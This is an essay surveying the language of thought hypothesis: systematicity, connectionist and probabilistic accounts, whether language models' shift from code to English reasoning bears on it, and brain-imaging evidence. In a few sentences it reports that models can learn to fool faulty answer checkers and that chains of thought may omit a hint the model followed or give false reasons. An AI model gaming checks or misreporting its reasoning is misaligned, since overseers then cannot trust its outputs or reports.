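Productivity needs explaining only if people's finite performance reflects an unlimited ability held back by limited resources. Fodor and Pylyshyn concede that this can't be proved in advance, and they rely more on an argument that doesn't assume it.

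### Why thoughts come in families

That argument is about systematicity. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Someone who learned English from a phrase book might know how to say only one of these, but a native speaker never does. Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that the two thoughts must consist of the same parts in a different arrangement. They expect the same of animals, so an animal that can learn to pick a picture of a square larger than a triangle should also be able to learn to pick one of a triangle larger than a square.

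Some critics doubt that thought is so systematic, and others explain systematicity without inner sentences. For example, an animal that has to track objects whose properties and relations keep changing would benefit from being able to represent many combinations of them.

The most direct connectionist reply is that networks can have structured representations too. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) object that Fodor and Pylyshyn assume connectionists do without such representations, when many had tried to build them.

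One method, which Paul Smolensky developed, uses vectors, or lists of numbers. Let $j$ and $g$ be the vectors for John and the girl, and let $u$ and $v$ be the vectors for the roles of lover and loved. The thought that John loves the girl becomes the table of numbers

$$T=j\,u^\top+g\,v^\top$$

If $u$ and $v$ have length 1 and are perpendicular, then multiplying $T$ by $u$ gives back $j$, the one who loves, and multiplying it by $v$ gives back $g$. Suppose that $j=(1,2)$, $g=(3,1)$, $u=(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $v=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. Then

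$$T=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\3&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Tu=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}$$

Every entry of $T$ mixes information about John with information about the girl, so no part of the table is a symbol for John. The table still contains the structure, because a simple operation can recover it. To represent the girl loving John, the network only has to swap $j$ and $g$.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's general answer to connectionism was that a network without structured representations cannot explain systematicity, while a network with them merely describes how the brain implements an inner language. They accept that someone could build a systematic network, but since someone could just as easily build an unsystematic one, connectionism doesn't explain why all minds are systematic. The first part of this reply is fair, but a similar complaint applies to symbolic systems. Symbols make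 systematicity easy to achieve but guarantee it only with the right grammar, since a programmer can also write a grammar in which "John" can be the lover but never the loved.

Chalmers rejects the second half of the dilemma. A network implements a symbolic program only if it carries out the same procedure in finer detail. But a network can also transform a whole vector at once, without first extracting the parts. It might turn an active sentence into a passive one this way. Chalmers thinks such operations account for much of what networks can do. The philosopher Murat Aydede suggests that a network whose operations respond to recoverable structure may still count as using Mentalese, even if the symbols aren't literal parts. The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as a language, as well as about the brain.

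### A looser version with six properties

Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), in *The best game in town*, defend the hypothesis without claiming that nothing else could explain thought. They describe six properties that make a format language-like:

| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete constituents | Each part can be removed separately | Deleting "square" from "pink square object" leaves "pink" |
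| Role-filler independence | A part stays the same in different roles | "John" in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" |
| Predicate–argument structure | Applying a description to something makes a claim that is true or false | "Mary is tall" |
| Logical operators | There are symbols for "not", "and", "or" and "if" | "Not in this cup" |
| Inferential promiscuity | Representations enter automatically into inferences | "A or B" and "not A" lead to "B" |
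| Abstract content | A symbol can stand for a category without further details | "Bottle", with no particular shape or colour |

A format can be more or less language-like, and it may not need any particular one of these properties. The main prediction is that these properties tend to occur together, so finding some of them in a mental system makes the others more likely. Different species, or different parts of one mind, may also have different languages of thought.

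Some of the evidence comes from how people track objects they see. People can follow a moving object while forgetting its colour, and they sometimes remember a feature of one object as belonging to another. This suggests that the mind represents objects and their features separately, as a sentence does. In a picture, the same patch shows both the colour and the shape, so it is harder to see how one could be lost or moved without the other.

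Evidence for logical operators is harder to interpret. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes experiments in which someone hides a reward in one of two cups and then shows a child or an animal that one cup is empty. A child or animal that chooses the other cup may be reasoning "A or B, not A, therefore B", or may just be avoiding the empty cup.

A harder version uses two pairs of cups with one reward in each pair. If one cup is empty, the other cup in that pair must contain a reward, while each cup in the second pair only might. Avoiding the empty cup is no longer enough to pick the cup that must contain a reward, but a child could perhaps still find it by imagining where the rewards are, without any symbol for "not". Researchers disagree about whether infants have such a symbol by 12 months or only by 17 to 19 months.

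Experiments with adults suggest that some logical processing is automatic. When people judge only whether a conclusion is true, they are slower and make more mistakes if its truth conflicts with the logic of the argument. For example, they take longer to reject a false conclusion if it follows from the premises. The effect persists when another task occupies their attention.

Lupyan (2023) argues in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?* that three of the six properties, namely discrete constituents, role-filler independence and logical operators, fit actual human thinking poorly. On this view, the hypothesis describes how people ought to think. Chalmers objects that the six properties mostly concern what representations are like, not how the mind computes with them. Evidence for the properties could therefore support Fodor's first three claims without supporting the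 fourth.

The looser version is also harder to refute, because if no single property is essential, a system with three of the six doesn't clearly support or contradict it. The looser version does predict that the properties cluster, but researchers can test this only if they look for all six in the same system and report the ones they don't find.

### Thoughts as small programs

Classical logic deals badly with uncertainty, which is a problem for a theory of everyday thinking. Noah Goodman, Joshua Tenenbaum and other cognitive scientists therefore combined inner symbols with probability. In their probabilistic language of thought, a concept is a small program built from simpler ones, and learning is a search for the program that best explains what the learner has seen.

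Quilty-Dunn and colleagues describe an experiment in which people learned invented words from examples. A "wudsy" might be the tallest object that is either blue or green. Models that stored only simple features or similarities to earlier examples matched people's learning poorly. Models that built every concept from a single logical operation did better, and models with separate operations for "and", "or", "not" and "if" did better still. The best models also had symbols for "all" and "some".

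These models choose between possible concepts using Bayes' rule:

$$P(h\mid d)\propto P(h)\,P(d\mid h)$$

Here $h$ is a possible concept and $d$ is the set of examples. $P(h)$ is usually higher for shorter programs, while $P(d\mid h)$ measures how well the program fits the examples, allowing for some errors. Suppose a learner initially thinks "blue" is four times as likely as the longer "blue or green", and each example has a 10% chance of a wrong label. If a green object is labelled "wudsy", that label has probability 0.9 under "blue or green" and 0.1 under "blue", a ratio of nine to one. The longer concept is then 9/4 = 2.25 times as likely as the shorter one, and about 20 times as likely after a second such object.

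In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026) extends this to reasoning about new situations. On this account, people build a small mental model for the problem at hand and discard it afterwards, rather than keeping one enormous model of the world.

A prototype reasons about sports results, such as "In the first race, Val and Gale lost to Sam and Kay." It works in three stages:

1. A language model translates the statement into a line of code recording who lost to whom, and translates a question, such as how hard Sam tried, into another line.
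2. The language model proposes relevant background knowledge in words, such as that athletes differ in strength and that their effort varies from race to race, and turns this into a program.
3. The system uses the program to calculate which strengths and efforts are probable given the results.

If the system then learns that one athlete had an energy drink, it can add a new variable to the program. After such surprises, its judgements were much closer to people's than were those of a language model reasoning only in words.

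Such a match does not prove that the mind uses a language of thought. Chalmers points out that Bayesian theories usually describe what the mind computes, not how, and that a network without symbols might produce the same judgements. In the article Chalmers was commenting on, Quilty-Dunn and colleagues hold that many of these models do aim to test particular formats, and the comparison of logical operations seems to be an example. But that comparison ranks only the models the researchers tried. Tenenbaum leaves open whether the brain works like the prototype and what form its languages of thought take.

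### Thinking in words, pictures and maps

Many people hear an inner voice when they think, which suggests that they may think in the language they speak. The philosopher Peter Carruthers has defended a moderate version of this view, in which specialised mental systems do much of their work without words, but natural language combines their results. On his account, some sentences in inner speech are part of the thinking rather than reports on it.

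Fodor's main argument against natural language as the basic medium of thought concerns how children learn to speak. To learn that "cat" refers to cats, a child must form the hypothesis that it does, which requires already being able to represent cats in some inner language. If the child had to learn that language in the same way, it would need another language to learn it in. Fodor concluded that people don't learn this inner language, Mentalese, at all. Critics found it absurd that people might have an unlearned concept of a carburettor. They proposed other ways of learning concepts, such as building them by analogy or by gradual changes in a network, and the argument fails if one of these works.

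English is also poorly suited to rules that operate on form. From "John and Mary are tall", one can infer that John is tall. But applying the same rule to "John and Mary are friends" gives "John are friends", as Fodor and Pylyshyn note. They take this to show either that English isn't the language of thought or that the rules of thought are subtler than those of standard logic. English sentences can be ambiguous in ways that thoughts are not. Someone who says "The chicken is ready to eat" normally knows whether they mean that the chicken is hungry or cooked.

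These arguments allow that people may think in words as well as in Mentalese. Tenenbaum holds that intelligence begins before language, but that people who have language also use it as a medium for planning and retrieving memories. Having an inner voice doesn't show whether a person thinks in words, because the sentences could be the thinking itself or its product.

Another alternative is that people think in mental images. When people judge whether two drawings show the same object from different angles, they usually take longer when the difference in angle is larger, as if they were turning an image in their minds. But a picture cannot easily express "if" or "not". A picture of an empty park doesn't distinguish "there is no rabbit in the park" from "there is no dog in the park".

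Maps have the same limitation with logic, but they raise a more serious problem for the argument from systematicity. A map that can show a church north of a pond can also show the pond north of the church, using the same symbols in different positions. Maps are therefore systematic without being sentences. Systematicity is good evidence that thoughts have reusable parts, but showing that those parts form a language requires further evidence, such as complex logical reasoning.

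Fodor accepted that images could exist alongside Mentalese, and many cognitive scientists think the mind uses several formats. For instance, an animal might find its way with a mental map, even if people do logic with inner sentences. The disagreement is then about how much thinking uses a language-like format.

### Neither English nor Python

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares Mentalese to formal logic and to the machine language of a computer. In some ways, Python may be closer to Mentalese than English is, because it has strict grammar and the meaning of a Python expression depends on its parts and their arrangement. But Python was designed for people to read and write, and a Python program does nothing until other software runs it, whereas Mentalese is supposed to be the medium in which the mind's own processes operate. Fodor and Pylyshyn say that the classical view doesn't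 depend on the details of real computers, so it doesn't favour any programming language.

If understanding a word of Mentalese meant looking up its meaning in another language, that language would need interpreting too, and so on forever. The usual answer is that people think in Mentalese without reading or interpreting it. According to *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mentalese isn't open to introspection either. People notice words and images while thinking, but Mentalese lies beneath these.

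For the same reason, the hypothesis doesn't predict what a thinker will write. Someone who believes that all whales are mammals can write it in English, Ukrainian, Python or logical notation, or draw a small circle labelled "whales" inside a larger one labelled "mammals". The same inner sentence could produce any of these. Predicting which one the person will choose requires a further theory of how thoughts become writing, including the effects of habit, training and the intended reader.

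Inferring the inner format from the text is just as uncertain, because different formats can produce the same text. Fodor and Pylyshyn's two machines both get from "A and B" to "A", but only one does it by operating on sentences. Telling them apart by their answers would require testing other cases, such as whether a machine that gets from "A and B" to "A" can also get from "C and D" to "C". Even that would be indirect evidence, since a network could have a separate connection for each case.

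## Does the shift count for or against a language of thought?

The move from code to words is not, on its own, evidence for or against a language of thought. English replaces a formal language when models train on correct answers, but a model's writing and its inner processing can have different formats. English mixed with algebra is also itself a system of symbols with a grammar.

### The argument from the shift

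The argument against a language of thought would go like this:

1. Training on correct answers strengthens whichever form of reasoning works best.
2. Models trained this way give up code, which is a formal language, for words, which are not.
3. A model thinks in the form in which it writes.
4. What holds for these models also holds for people.
5. So effective human thinking does not take place in a formal inner language.

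Nobody seems to have published this argument, so this version is a reconstruction. Steps 3 and 4 are easy to overlook, but without them the conclusion would be only about what models write.

Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B stopped using code on logic puzzles as well as mathematics. They speculate that rewarding correct answers steers the model towards a "more natural, language-based reasoning pattern". This describes how the model writes and doesn't establish what format it thinks in.

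Rothschild (2024) makes the closest published argument, in *Language and Thought*. Rothschild observes that the only AI systems that reason well across many subjects are those trained on large amounts of language, and explains that language leaves out so much irrelevant detail that it is much easier to predict what comes next. The sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 200 bits to store, while a 15-second video of the theft takes about 12 million. Rothschild concludes that natural language can serve as a medium of thought, and adds in a 2026 note that reasoning models support this.

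This does little to support the argument from the shift, because the comparison is between words and video, and a program leaves out irrelevant detail too. Rothschild prefers English to narrower notations, such as the one for chess games, because English can describe almost anything, but that range helps little on a competition mathematics problem. Rothschild also counts natural language as a symbolic system, so the conclusion is about which symbols a thinker uses.

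Rothschild also makes a more direct case against Fodor. Language models show that a system can learn to reason in natural language without first having a language of thought, a possibility Fodor dismissed. This is a fair challenge to Fodor's account of learning. But a network that starts without an inner language could still develop one during training, so it doesn't follow that a trained model reasons without one.

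Rothschild is cautious about drawing conclusions about people from language models. Language models begin with much less built-in structure than a child and learn from far more text than anyone could read, while infants and animals can reason about objects and causes without words. Fodor's case for Mentalese was also based on theories of human psychology, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, so a language model's output could affect that case only through some further theory connecting models with people.

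### Does training find the best form?

Training on correct answers favours what a model already tends to write as well as what works, so it does not always strengthen the form that works best. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B came to write more code even when a coin toss decided the reward. Training also can't reward what a model never tries. *Checking the Checkers* notes that a model can't learn to exploit a faulty checker if it never produces the text that fools the checker.

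*ORION* (Tanmay, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment inspired by Fodor's hypothesis. The researchers took small models that already reasoned at length in English and taught them a compact notation, which they named Mentalese. Its rules forbid ordinary sentences. In one example, a line sets up the equation |180 − 5.5w| = 110, further lines solve its two cases, and a subtraction gives the answer, 40.

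The models first learned to imitate about 40,000 solutions in this notation, and then went through reinforcement learning. One model with 1.5 billion parameters had these average results over six mathematics tests:

| Stage | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in English | 37.5% | 5,794 |
| After imitating the notation | 13.2% | 158 |
| After GRPO | 36.8% | 435 |

The model regained nearly all its accuracy with answers less than a tenth as long as before, but this run limited answers to about 1,000 tokens. When Tanmay and colleagues allowed 4,000 or 8,000, training tended to bring back long explanations in English. They think this happened because some of the long explanations were correct and so earned the reward. The length limit therefore partly determined whether the model kept its formal notation.

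Neither outcome tests Fodor's hypothesis, because his Mentalese is not a notation anyone writes. But the experiment counts against the idea that rewarding correct answers always moves models away from formal reasoning.

Model size and access to an interpreter can also change the direction of the shift. Zhao and colleagues' smallest models settled on code while some larger ones settled on words, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B moved towards words without an interpreter but towards code with one. If a model thought in whatever form it wrote, the runs with an interpreter would support the opposite conclusion, that effective thinking is formal. *Computational Thinking Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), which describes training with executed code, says that reinforcement learning promotes "structured, computationally grounded reasoning behavior". Anyone who uses the move to words as evidence about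 thought would have to explain why the move to code doesn't count equally.

### From one symbol system to another

Sentences in ordinary language can share much of code's formal structure, although the second step of the argument treats only code as formal. For example, "if n is even, then n² is even" has much the same structure as a line of Python that tests whether n is even and then records a fact about n². Both have a reusable symbol for n, a symbol for "if", and rules for combining them. The algebra in most mathematical answers is also as strict as the code.

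The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone can write a sentence in Morse code, carve it in stone or store it in a row of electrical switches without changing its structure. A model that switches from Python to English keeps most of the language-like properties of its reasoning, but it would lose some of them if it switched to pictures or maps.

Philosophers also disagree about whether an inner language would have to resemble code. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) distinguishes versions of the hypothesis modelled on formal languages from those modelled on natural language, and argues that they share a core. Unlike Fodor, the linguist Noam Chomsky was not convinced by the arguments for a language of thought separate from natural language. So even if the shift revealed how models think, it might favour Chomsky's position over Fodor's without showing that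 thought has no language.

A narrower version of the argument is more plausible. Python requires every expression to have one exact meaning, while English allows ambiguity. If models can do difficult mathematics in English, perhaps effective reasoning doesn't need a language as strict as Python. This is a reasonable conclusion about written reasoning, but applying it to thought requires the third step.

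### The written medium and the inner format

Someone who multiplies 347 by 86 on paper writes columns of digits. If they switch to an abacus, they move beads instead, but nobody would conclude that they used to think in columns and now think in beads. The paper and the abacus are aids that hold intermediate results, and people choose between them for reasons such as speed and habit.

A chain of thought may be an aid of this kind. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how a language model turns each token into a list of numbers, which its layers repeatedly update. The same layers handle Python and English. A reader sees only the tokens, so the format of the processing between them could stay the same when the model switches languages.

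The training reward depends on the final answer. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, nothing in this objective requires a chain of thought to describe the model's reasoning accurately. A model given a misleading hint, for instance, may follow it without mentioning it in the chain.

Chalmers discusses the same problem in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where he compares chains of thought with people thinking out loud. What people say often gives some insight into their reasoning, but not always, and chains of thought often give false reasons for a model's answer. These failures are omissions and errors in the chain's content, not its format. Still, if a chain can fail to show which information the model used, it is poor evidence of how the model encoded that information.

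### Thoughts as hidden variables

*On the Thinking-Language Modeling Gap in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model that treats thoughts as hidden variables and text as tokens that express them. In its main example, two premises, $C_1$ and $C_2$, together determine a conclusion, $A$.

A writer who has all three in mind can put them in any order, as in "heating a gas makes it expand if the pressure stays the same". But a language model predicts one token at a time. When it has to predict "expand", it has seen the premise about heat but not the one about pressure. In simplified form, it learns

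$$\Pr(A\mid C_1)=\sum_{c}\Pr(C_2=c)\,\Pr(A\mid C_1,C_2=c)$$

Suppose the heated gas expands only if the pressure stays the same, and the pressure does stay the same in 80% of the cases people write about. The model then learns to predict expansion with probability 0.8 whenever a text mentions heating, whatever the pressure does in that case.

Liu and colleagues also prove that a model can go wrong even if it knows exactly how the premises determine the conclusion. If it recovers both premises from their wording with probability $u$, the KL divergence between the correct prediction and the model's own is at least

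$$\frac{(1-u)^2\,V^2}{2}$$

$V$ measures how far off the model's prediction is when it misunderstands the premises, from 0 (no difference) to 2 (complete disagreement). With $V=2$, the minimum error is 0.08 if the model understands the premises 80% of the time and 0.5 if it understands them 50% of the time.

To test this, they gave GPT-4o-mini sentences such as "The manager promoted the housekeeper because she appreciated the dedication" and asked who "she" was. They added sentences that helped identify the right person, irrelevant sentences, or both. Accuracy was 76% with the most help and no distractions, and 48% with no help and the most distractions. Asking the model to expand on the relevant information improved accuracy in all nine combinations of help and distraction, by 2 to 8 percentage points. Asking it to repeat that information improved accuracy in seven, by up to 11 points.

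A prompt that combined the two instructions had mixed results elsewhere. In one puzzle, models were told how many brothers and sisters Alice has and had to work out how many sisters her brother has. He has one more sister than Alice does, because Alice is his sister too. Compared with asking for step-by-step reasoning, one version of the combined prompt raised Qwen2-72B's accuracy from 9% to 52.5%, but Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 18% to 16.5%.

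These experiments show that wording affects what a model manages to infer, so a change of style could make a model more accurate without changing the format of its processing. But the experiments are not evidence that models have a language of thought. Liu and colleagues assume the hidden thoughts to build their mathematical model, and these thoughts are just variables with values. They have no grammar, so a map or a list of numbers could encode them equally well.

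Their analysis also gives no reason to expect a move from code to words. A program has to obtain $C_1$ and $C_2$ before it can compute $A$, so code avoids the misleading order that English allows.

### When the text is part of the thinking

The idea that a model thinks in what it writes is most plausible when the writing affects what the model does next. A model's chain of thought becomes part of its input as it generates, so changing the chain can change the answer, whereas a report written after someone has finished thinking can't affect the thinking it describes.

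*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking* (2025) makes this idea precise by treating reasoning tokens as "thought actions". They change nothing in the outside situation, $s$, but they do change the model's thought state, $\tau$. Writing a token helps if it increases the expected reward, so that

$$v(s,\tau_{\text{after}})>v(s,\tau_{\text{before}})$$

A model might have a 20% chance of solving a problem if it answers immediately and a 70% chance after writing "36 + 81 = 117". On this description, the chain of thought is the thought state.

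The case is stronger for problems whose steps depend on one another and which a single pass through the network can't complete. Millière and Buckner note that chains of thought let models solve such problems. The model cannot have worked out the whole solution before it starts writing, so the text must be more than a report of a finished thought.

But text can help a model even when its meaning doesn't contribute to the answer. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that whether a chain of reasoning is valid can have surprisingly little to do with whether the answer is correct, and that models sometimes perform better after training on invalid or nonsensical chains. In those cases, the extra tokens may help mainly by giving the network more opportunities to compute. A person's scratchpad is different because each written step is normally a key part of what goes into the next.

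A model also does a lot of processing between tokens, none of it in English or Python. So at most, the model thinks partly in text and partly in some other format. Carruthers divides human thought in a similar way.

If the text is part of the thinking, the shift still doesn't show that models think without a language. They would have used sentences with parts and grammar both before and after training, but in English instead of Python afterwards. This would contradict Fodor's claim that the language of thought is distinct from any spoken language, but leave most of the rest of the hypothesis intact.

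### Is there one process behind both forms?

Another result could support a language of thought. When Tong and colleagues compared forms of reasoning on algorithmic problems, models were right about 17% of the time whether they reasoned in words or simulated their own programs. Such similar scores would be quite a coincidence if English and Python involved different ways of thinking. They are easier to explain if a single inner process can express its steps in either language, which is roughly what Mentalese is supposed to do.

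However, two unrelated processes with similar skill would also get similar scores. For example, a pocket calculator and a person with an abacus agree on nearly every sum, although they work in different ways.

Whether the two forms succeeded on the same problems is more informative, and the published statistics allow an estimate. The gap of 0.15 percentage points amounts to about 30 of the study's 20,034 paired answers. The test for a difference used only pairs in which one form was right and the other wrong, and gave a p-value of 0.39. A gap of 30 answers gives that value only if there were about 1,200 such pairs, or 6% of the total. Both forms were therefore right in about 14% of pairs. If success in one form were independent of success in the other, both would have been right in only about 3%.

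We would expect this overlap from a single process, but the difficulty of the problems could also explain it. If about 14% of the problems were easy for any competent method and the rest were very hard, unrelated processes would mostly succeed on the same problems. The two conditions also shared some reasoning by design, because the models explained in words what their programs would do.

Comparing wrong answers would be a better test. When a problem has thousands of possible wrong answers, unrelated processes should rarely produce the same one. If the model repeatedly made the same unusual mistake in words and in code, that would suggest a shared process, unless it had misread the question both times. Even then, the shared process could work with something other than sentences.

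### Evidence that fits both hypotheses

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much the shift should change someone's mind. Let $L$ be the hypothesis that a model's inner processing uses a language-like format, and $N$ the hypothesis that it doesn't. If $E$ is the observation that the model moves from code to words, then

$$\frac{P(L\mid E)}{P(N\mid E)}=\frac{P(L)}{P(N)}\times\frac{P(E\mid L)}{P(E\mid N)}$$

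The last fraction compares how strongly the two hypotheses predict the observation. Suppose someone starts with a 25% belief in $L$, or odds of 1 to 3, and expects a move to words with probability 0.7 under either hypothesis. The last fraction is then 0.7/0.7 = 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 3 and the belief stays at 25%.

Whether the shift counts for or against a language of thought doesn't depend on how surprising it is. If the shift had a probability of 0.01 under both hypotheses, the ratio of the two probabilities would still be 1, so the shift would favor neither hypothesis.

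Equal probabilities are reasonable here because the known causes of the shift work the same way under both hypotheses. With or without inner sentences, a model would lose reward when it guessed a program's output wrongly, train more often on the form it already preferred, and benefit from an interpreter.

A small error in these probabilities would not matter much for one model. If the probability of the shift under $L$ were 0.6 instead of 0.7, the belief in $L$ would fall from 25% to about 22%. But treating ten models as ten independent pieces of evidence would repeat the error ten times, and the belief would fall below 7%. The Qwen2.5 models share training data, so they are far from independent.

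### A shift that would be evidence

A shift could be informative if the known causes didn't predict it. Suppose researchers built several unrelated models from scratch and taught them two invented notations for describing where things are. One would use sentences, such as "the church is north of the pond", and the other would place symbols for the church and the pond on a grid, like a map.

The researchers would give the models equal practice with both notations and check that both worked equally well throughout training. Neither notation could be shorter than the other or have help from outside software. If the notations didn't differ in accuracy or frequency, some models should drift toward one and some toward the other.

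If nearly all the models moved to sentences, even on problems about maps, a language-like inner format would be a good explanation, because a model with that format would have less to translate. A consistent move to the grid would be evidence against such a format. The models would also need different designs, since a network that reads and writes one token at a time might handle sentences more easily whatever its inner format.

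Suppose a consistent move to sentences had a probability of 0.8 if the models' inner format were language-like and 0.4 if it weren't. Observing the move would then double the odds of a language-like format. For someone who started at 25%, the odds would rise from 1:3 to 2:3, which is a probability of 40%.

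## What do brains and model internals show about the format of thought?

When adults do logic or mathematics or read computer code, they mostly use brain areas outside those that process language. In at least one language model, questions in English, French and Chinese activate many of the same internal components. Both findings suggest that thinking can be largely independent of any particular spoken language, as the language of thought hypothesis claims. Much less evidence supports the hypothesis's claims that thoughts have parts combined by grammar and that thinking operates on the form of thoughts.

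### The brain's language network

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow changes in local brain activity. To find the areas that process language, researchers compare scans of a person reading sentences with scans of the same person reading made-up words. The areas that respond more to sentences, mainly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, form the language network.

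*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews two decades of research on this network. The network responds to speech, writing and signing, both when people understand language and when they produce it, and it is sensitive to grammar and word meanings. If people think in sentences of the language they speak, the network should be active while they think, and damage to it should impair their thinking.

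Neither prediction has held for the kinds of thinking researchers have tested. The network is largely inactive when people do mathematics or logic, read computer code, or consider what someone else believes. Some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke, can still solve mathematical problems, plan, and reason about causes. People with Down syndrome or Williams syndrome often show the opposite pattern, with nearly typical language but impaired reasoning.

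The case is less complete for children. Deaf children who grow up with little access to any language develop some kinds of reasoning more slowly, but can still learn mathematics and work out chains of cause and effect. Language evidently helps people learn, even if they don't need it to reason.

### Logic inside and outside the scanner

Logic is a demanding test because logical arguments resemble sentences more than most other kinds of thinking do. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, scanned 29 adults, at least 17 of whom did each of these tasks:

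- **Number rules.** Participants worked out how one list of numbers became another. For example, 5 7 becomes 7 5 7 and 6 8 becomes 8 6 8, perhaps by copying the last number to the front. For comparison, they also applied rules that the researchers had revealed.
- **Syllogisms.** Participants judged whether a conclusion followed from two premises. Easy problems went from "if A then B" and "A" to "B", while hard ones went from "if A then B" and "not B" to "not A".
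- **Patterns.** Participants looked for the odd one out among four geometric designs. They could solve the easy problems at a glance, but the hard ones required finding a rule.

The table shows how much more strongly the language network responded to the first condition in each comparison than to the second:

| Comparison | Extra response (% change in signal) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences against made-up words | 1.55 | below 0.0001 |
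| Finding a number rule against applying one | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Hard against easy syllogisms | −0.04 | 0.71 |
| Hard against easy patterns | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Finding a number rule produced a reliable response in the network, but only about a sixth as large as the response to sentences. Harder syllogisms produced no more response than easier ones. The network responded strongly to both, but participants had to read them, so this would happen even if the logic took place elsewhere.

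Easy syllogisms also require deduction, so comparing them with hard ones would miss any language processing that both use. The result shows that harder deduction doesn't need more language processing, but deduction might still need some.

The researchers therefore also tested two men with severe aphasia, S.A. and G.S., who performed at or near chance on several tests of grammar. Both had great difficulty telling who did what to whom in sentences such as "The diver splashed the dolphin." Yet S.A. found 19 of 25 number rules and G.S. found 39 of 40, and neither differed significantly from a group of 40 people without aphasia. G.S. could also draw diagrams of some of the rules. On a standard test of pattern puzzles, the men scored 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average for their ages.

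These results are strong evidence that someone can find abstract rules without a working grammar of English. They are weaker evidence about pure deduction, because the syllogisms were in words and the patients couldn't take that test. Both men also lost their language as adults, so they may have learned to reason with its help.

### Mathematics and computer code

Amalric and Dehaene (2016), in *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians*, scanned 15 professional mathematicians and 15 non-mathematicians of equal academic standing. Participants heard statements and had four seconds to consider whether each was true, false or meaningless. Some statements were about advanced mathematics, such as measures over compact groups, and others were about history or nature.

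When the mathematicians considered mathematical statements, areas on both sides of the brain became active, including parietal areas that also respond to numbers. Algebra, analysis, geometry and topology all activated these areas. The areas that responded more to meaningful mathematical statements than to meaningless ones barely overlapped with the corresponding areas for general knowledge, and the small overlap was outside the classical language areas.

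Difficulty doesn't explain the result. The mathematicians were right about equally often on both kinds of statement (63% and 65%), and the researchers found the same areas when they compared easy mathematics with hard general knowledge. Even algebra, whose nested expressions resemble grammar, produced little activity in the language areas.

*Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions* (Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues, 2020) provides the closest human parallel to a model that can reason in code or in words. Each problem had one version in code and another in ordinary sentences. Participants saw only one version of any problem and had to predict the result. Twenty-four people worked with Python and 19 with ScratchJr, a graphical programming language for children.

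The language network responded much less to code than to sentences. Code produced a stronger response in the multiple demand network, frontal and parietal areas that become active during many kinds of difficult tasks. The language network responded more to Python than to made-up words, but the English in Python doesn't explain this, because replacing English variable names with Japanese ones made no difference, even for people who knew no Japanese.

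Solving these problems involves reading the notation and carrying out the steps it describes. For example, to predict what a program prints when it adds three numbers, someone has to understand the program and then do the addition. The steps were the same in the code and word versions, so the differences reflect how people process the notation. Changing from code to words can therefore change which brain areas people use, but this doesn't show whether they represent the steps themselves differently.

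In *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2020) scanned expert programmers while they read short Python functions or scrambled versions of them. The areas that responded more to real functions overlapped most with the areas for formal logic, less with those for mathematics, and little with those for language. Only half the participants showed more overlap with language than expected by chance.

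The activity in these areas also depended on the program's structure. From patterns of activity alone, a classifier could tell whether someone was reading a loop or an "if" statement with 65% to 68% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. This is somewhat relevant to combinatorial structure because it shows that the areas carry information about how a program is organised. But they could carry it without containing separate symbols for "for" and "if".

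### Why this doesn't establish Mentalese

If people reasoned in English sentences, they would need the brain areas that store English words and grammar. People who reason well without those areas are therefore evidence against English as the basic medium of reasoning. Mentalese is one alternative, but people could also reason with mental images, maps, or patterns of activity that have no separate symbols.

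Kean and colleagues set out several such possibilities. People might build a mental model of a situation and inspect it, which should engage brain areas for spatial imagery and working memory. They might reuse templates from familiar situations, or apply rules to abstract symbols. Kean and colleagues think the most promising version of this symbolic account may be the probabilistic language of thought, in which concepts are small programs. Their number rules can be written as short programs, but someone could also find such a rule by imagining the numbers moving around.

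The location of brain activity is only weak evidence about the format of thought, because different areas could use the same format and one area could use several. Finding number rules and solving patterns engaged the multiple demand network, while harder syllogisms engaged a different set of frontal and parietal areas. Fedorenko and colleagues leave open whether human thought uses symbols, networks without symbols, or both.

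Better evidence for inner structure comes from an experiment in which people listened to sequences of two sounds. A sequence such as ABABABAB has a short description, "AB four times", while an irregular sequence of the same length needs a longer one. *Brain-imaging evidence for compression of binary sound sequences in human memory* measured each sequence's complexity using a formal language for such descriptions. Complexity affected activity in all the brain areas the researchers had identified as mathematical, but the results in the language areas were very different.

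This supports the claim about combinatorial structure, because the theory predicts brain activity from the way a sequence breaks into parts. The researchers conclude that the brain has several internal languages for different kinds of material. But a correlation with complexity doesn't show that the brain stores a description in symbols, because any system that processes regular sequences more easily than irregular ones might produce a similar pattern.

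### Replies from defenders of inner speech

One reply is that the patients who reason well haven't lost enough language. Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, point out that many such patients have lost grammar but can still match single words to pictures. These patients may still have inner speech. Baldo and colleagues found worse reasoning in people with more severe language impairments, who could neither produce meaningful language nor reliably understand simple words.

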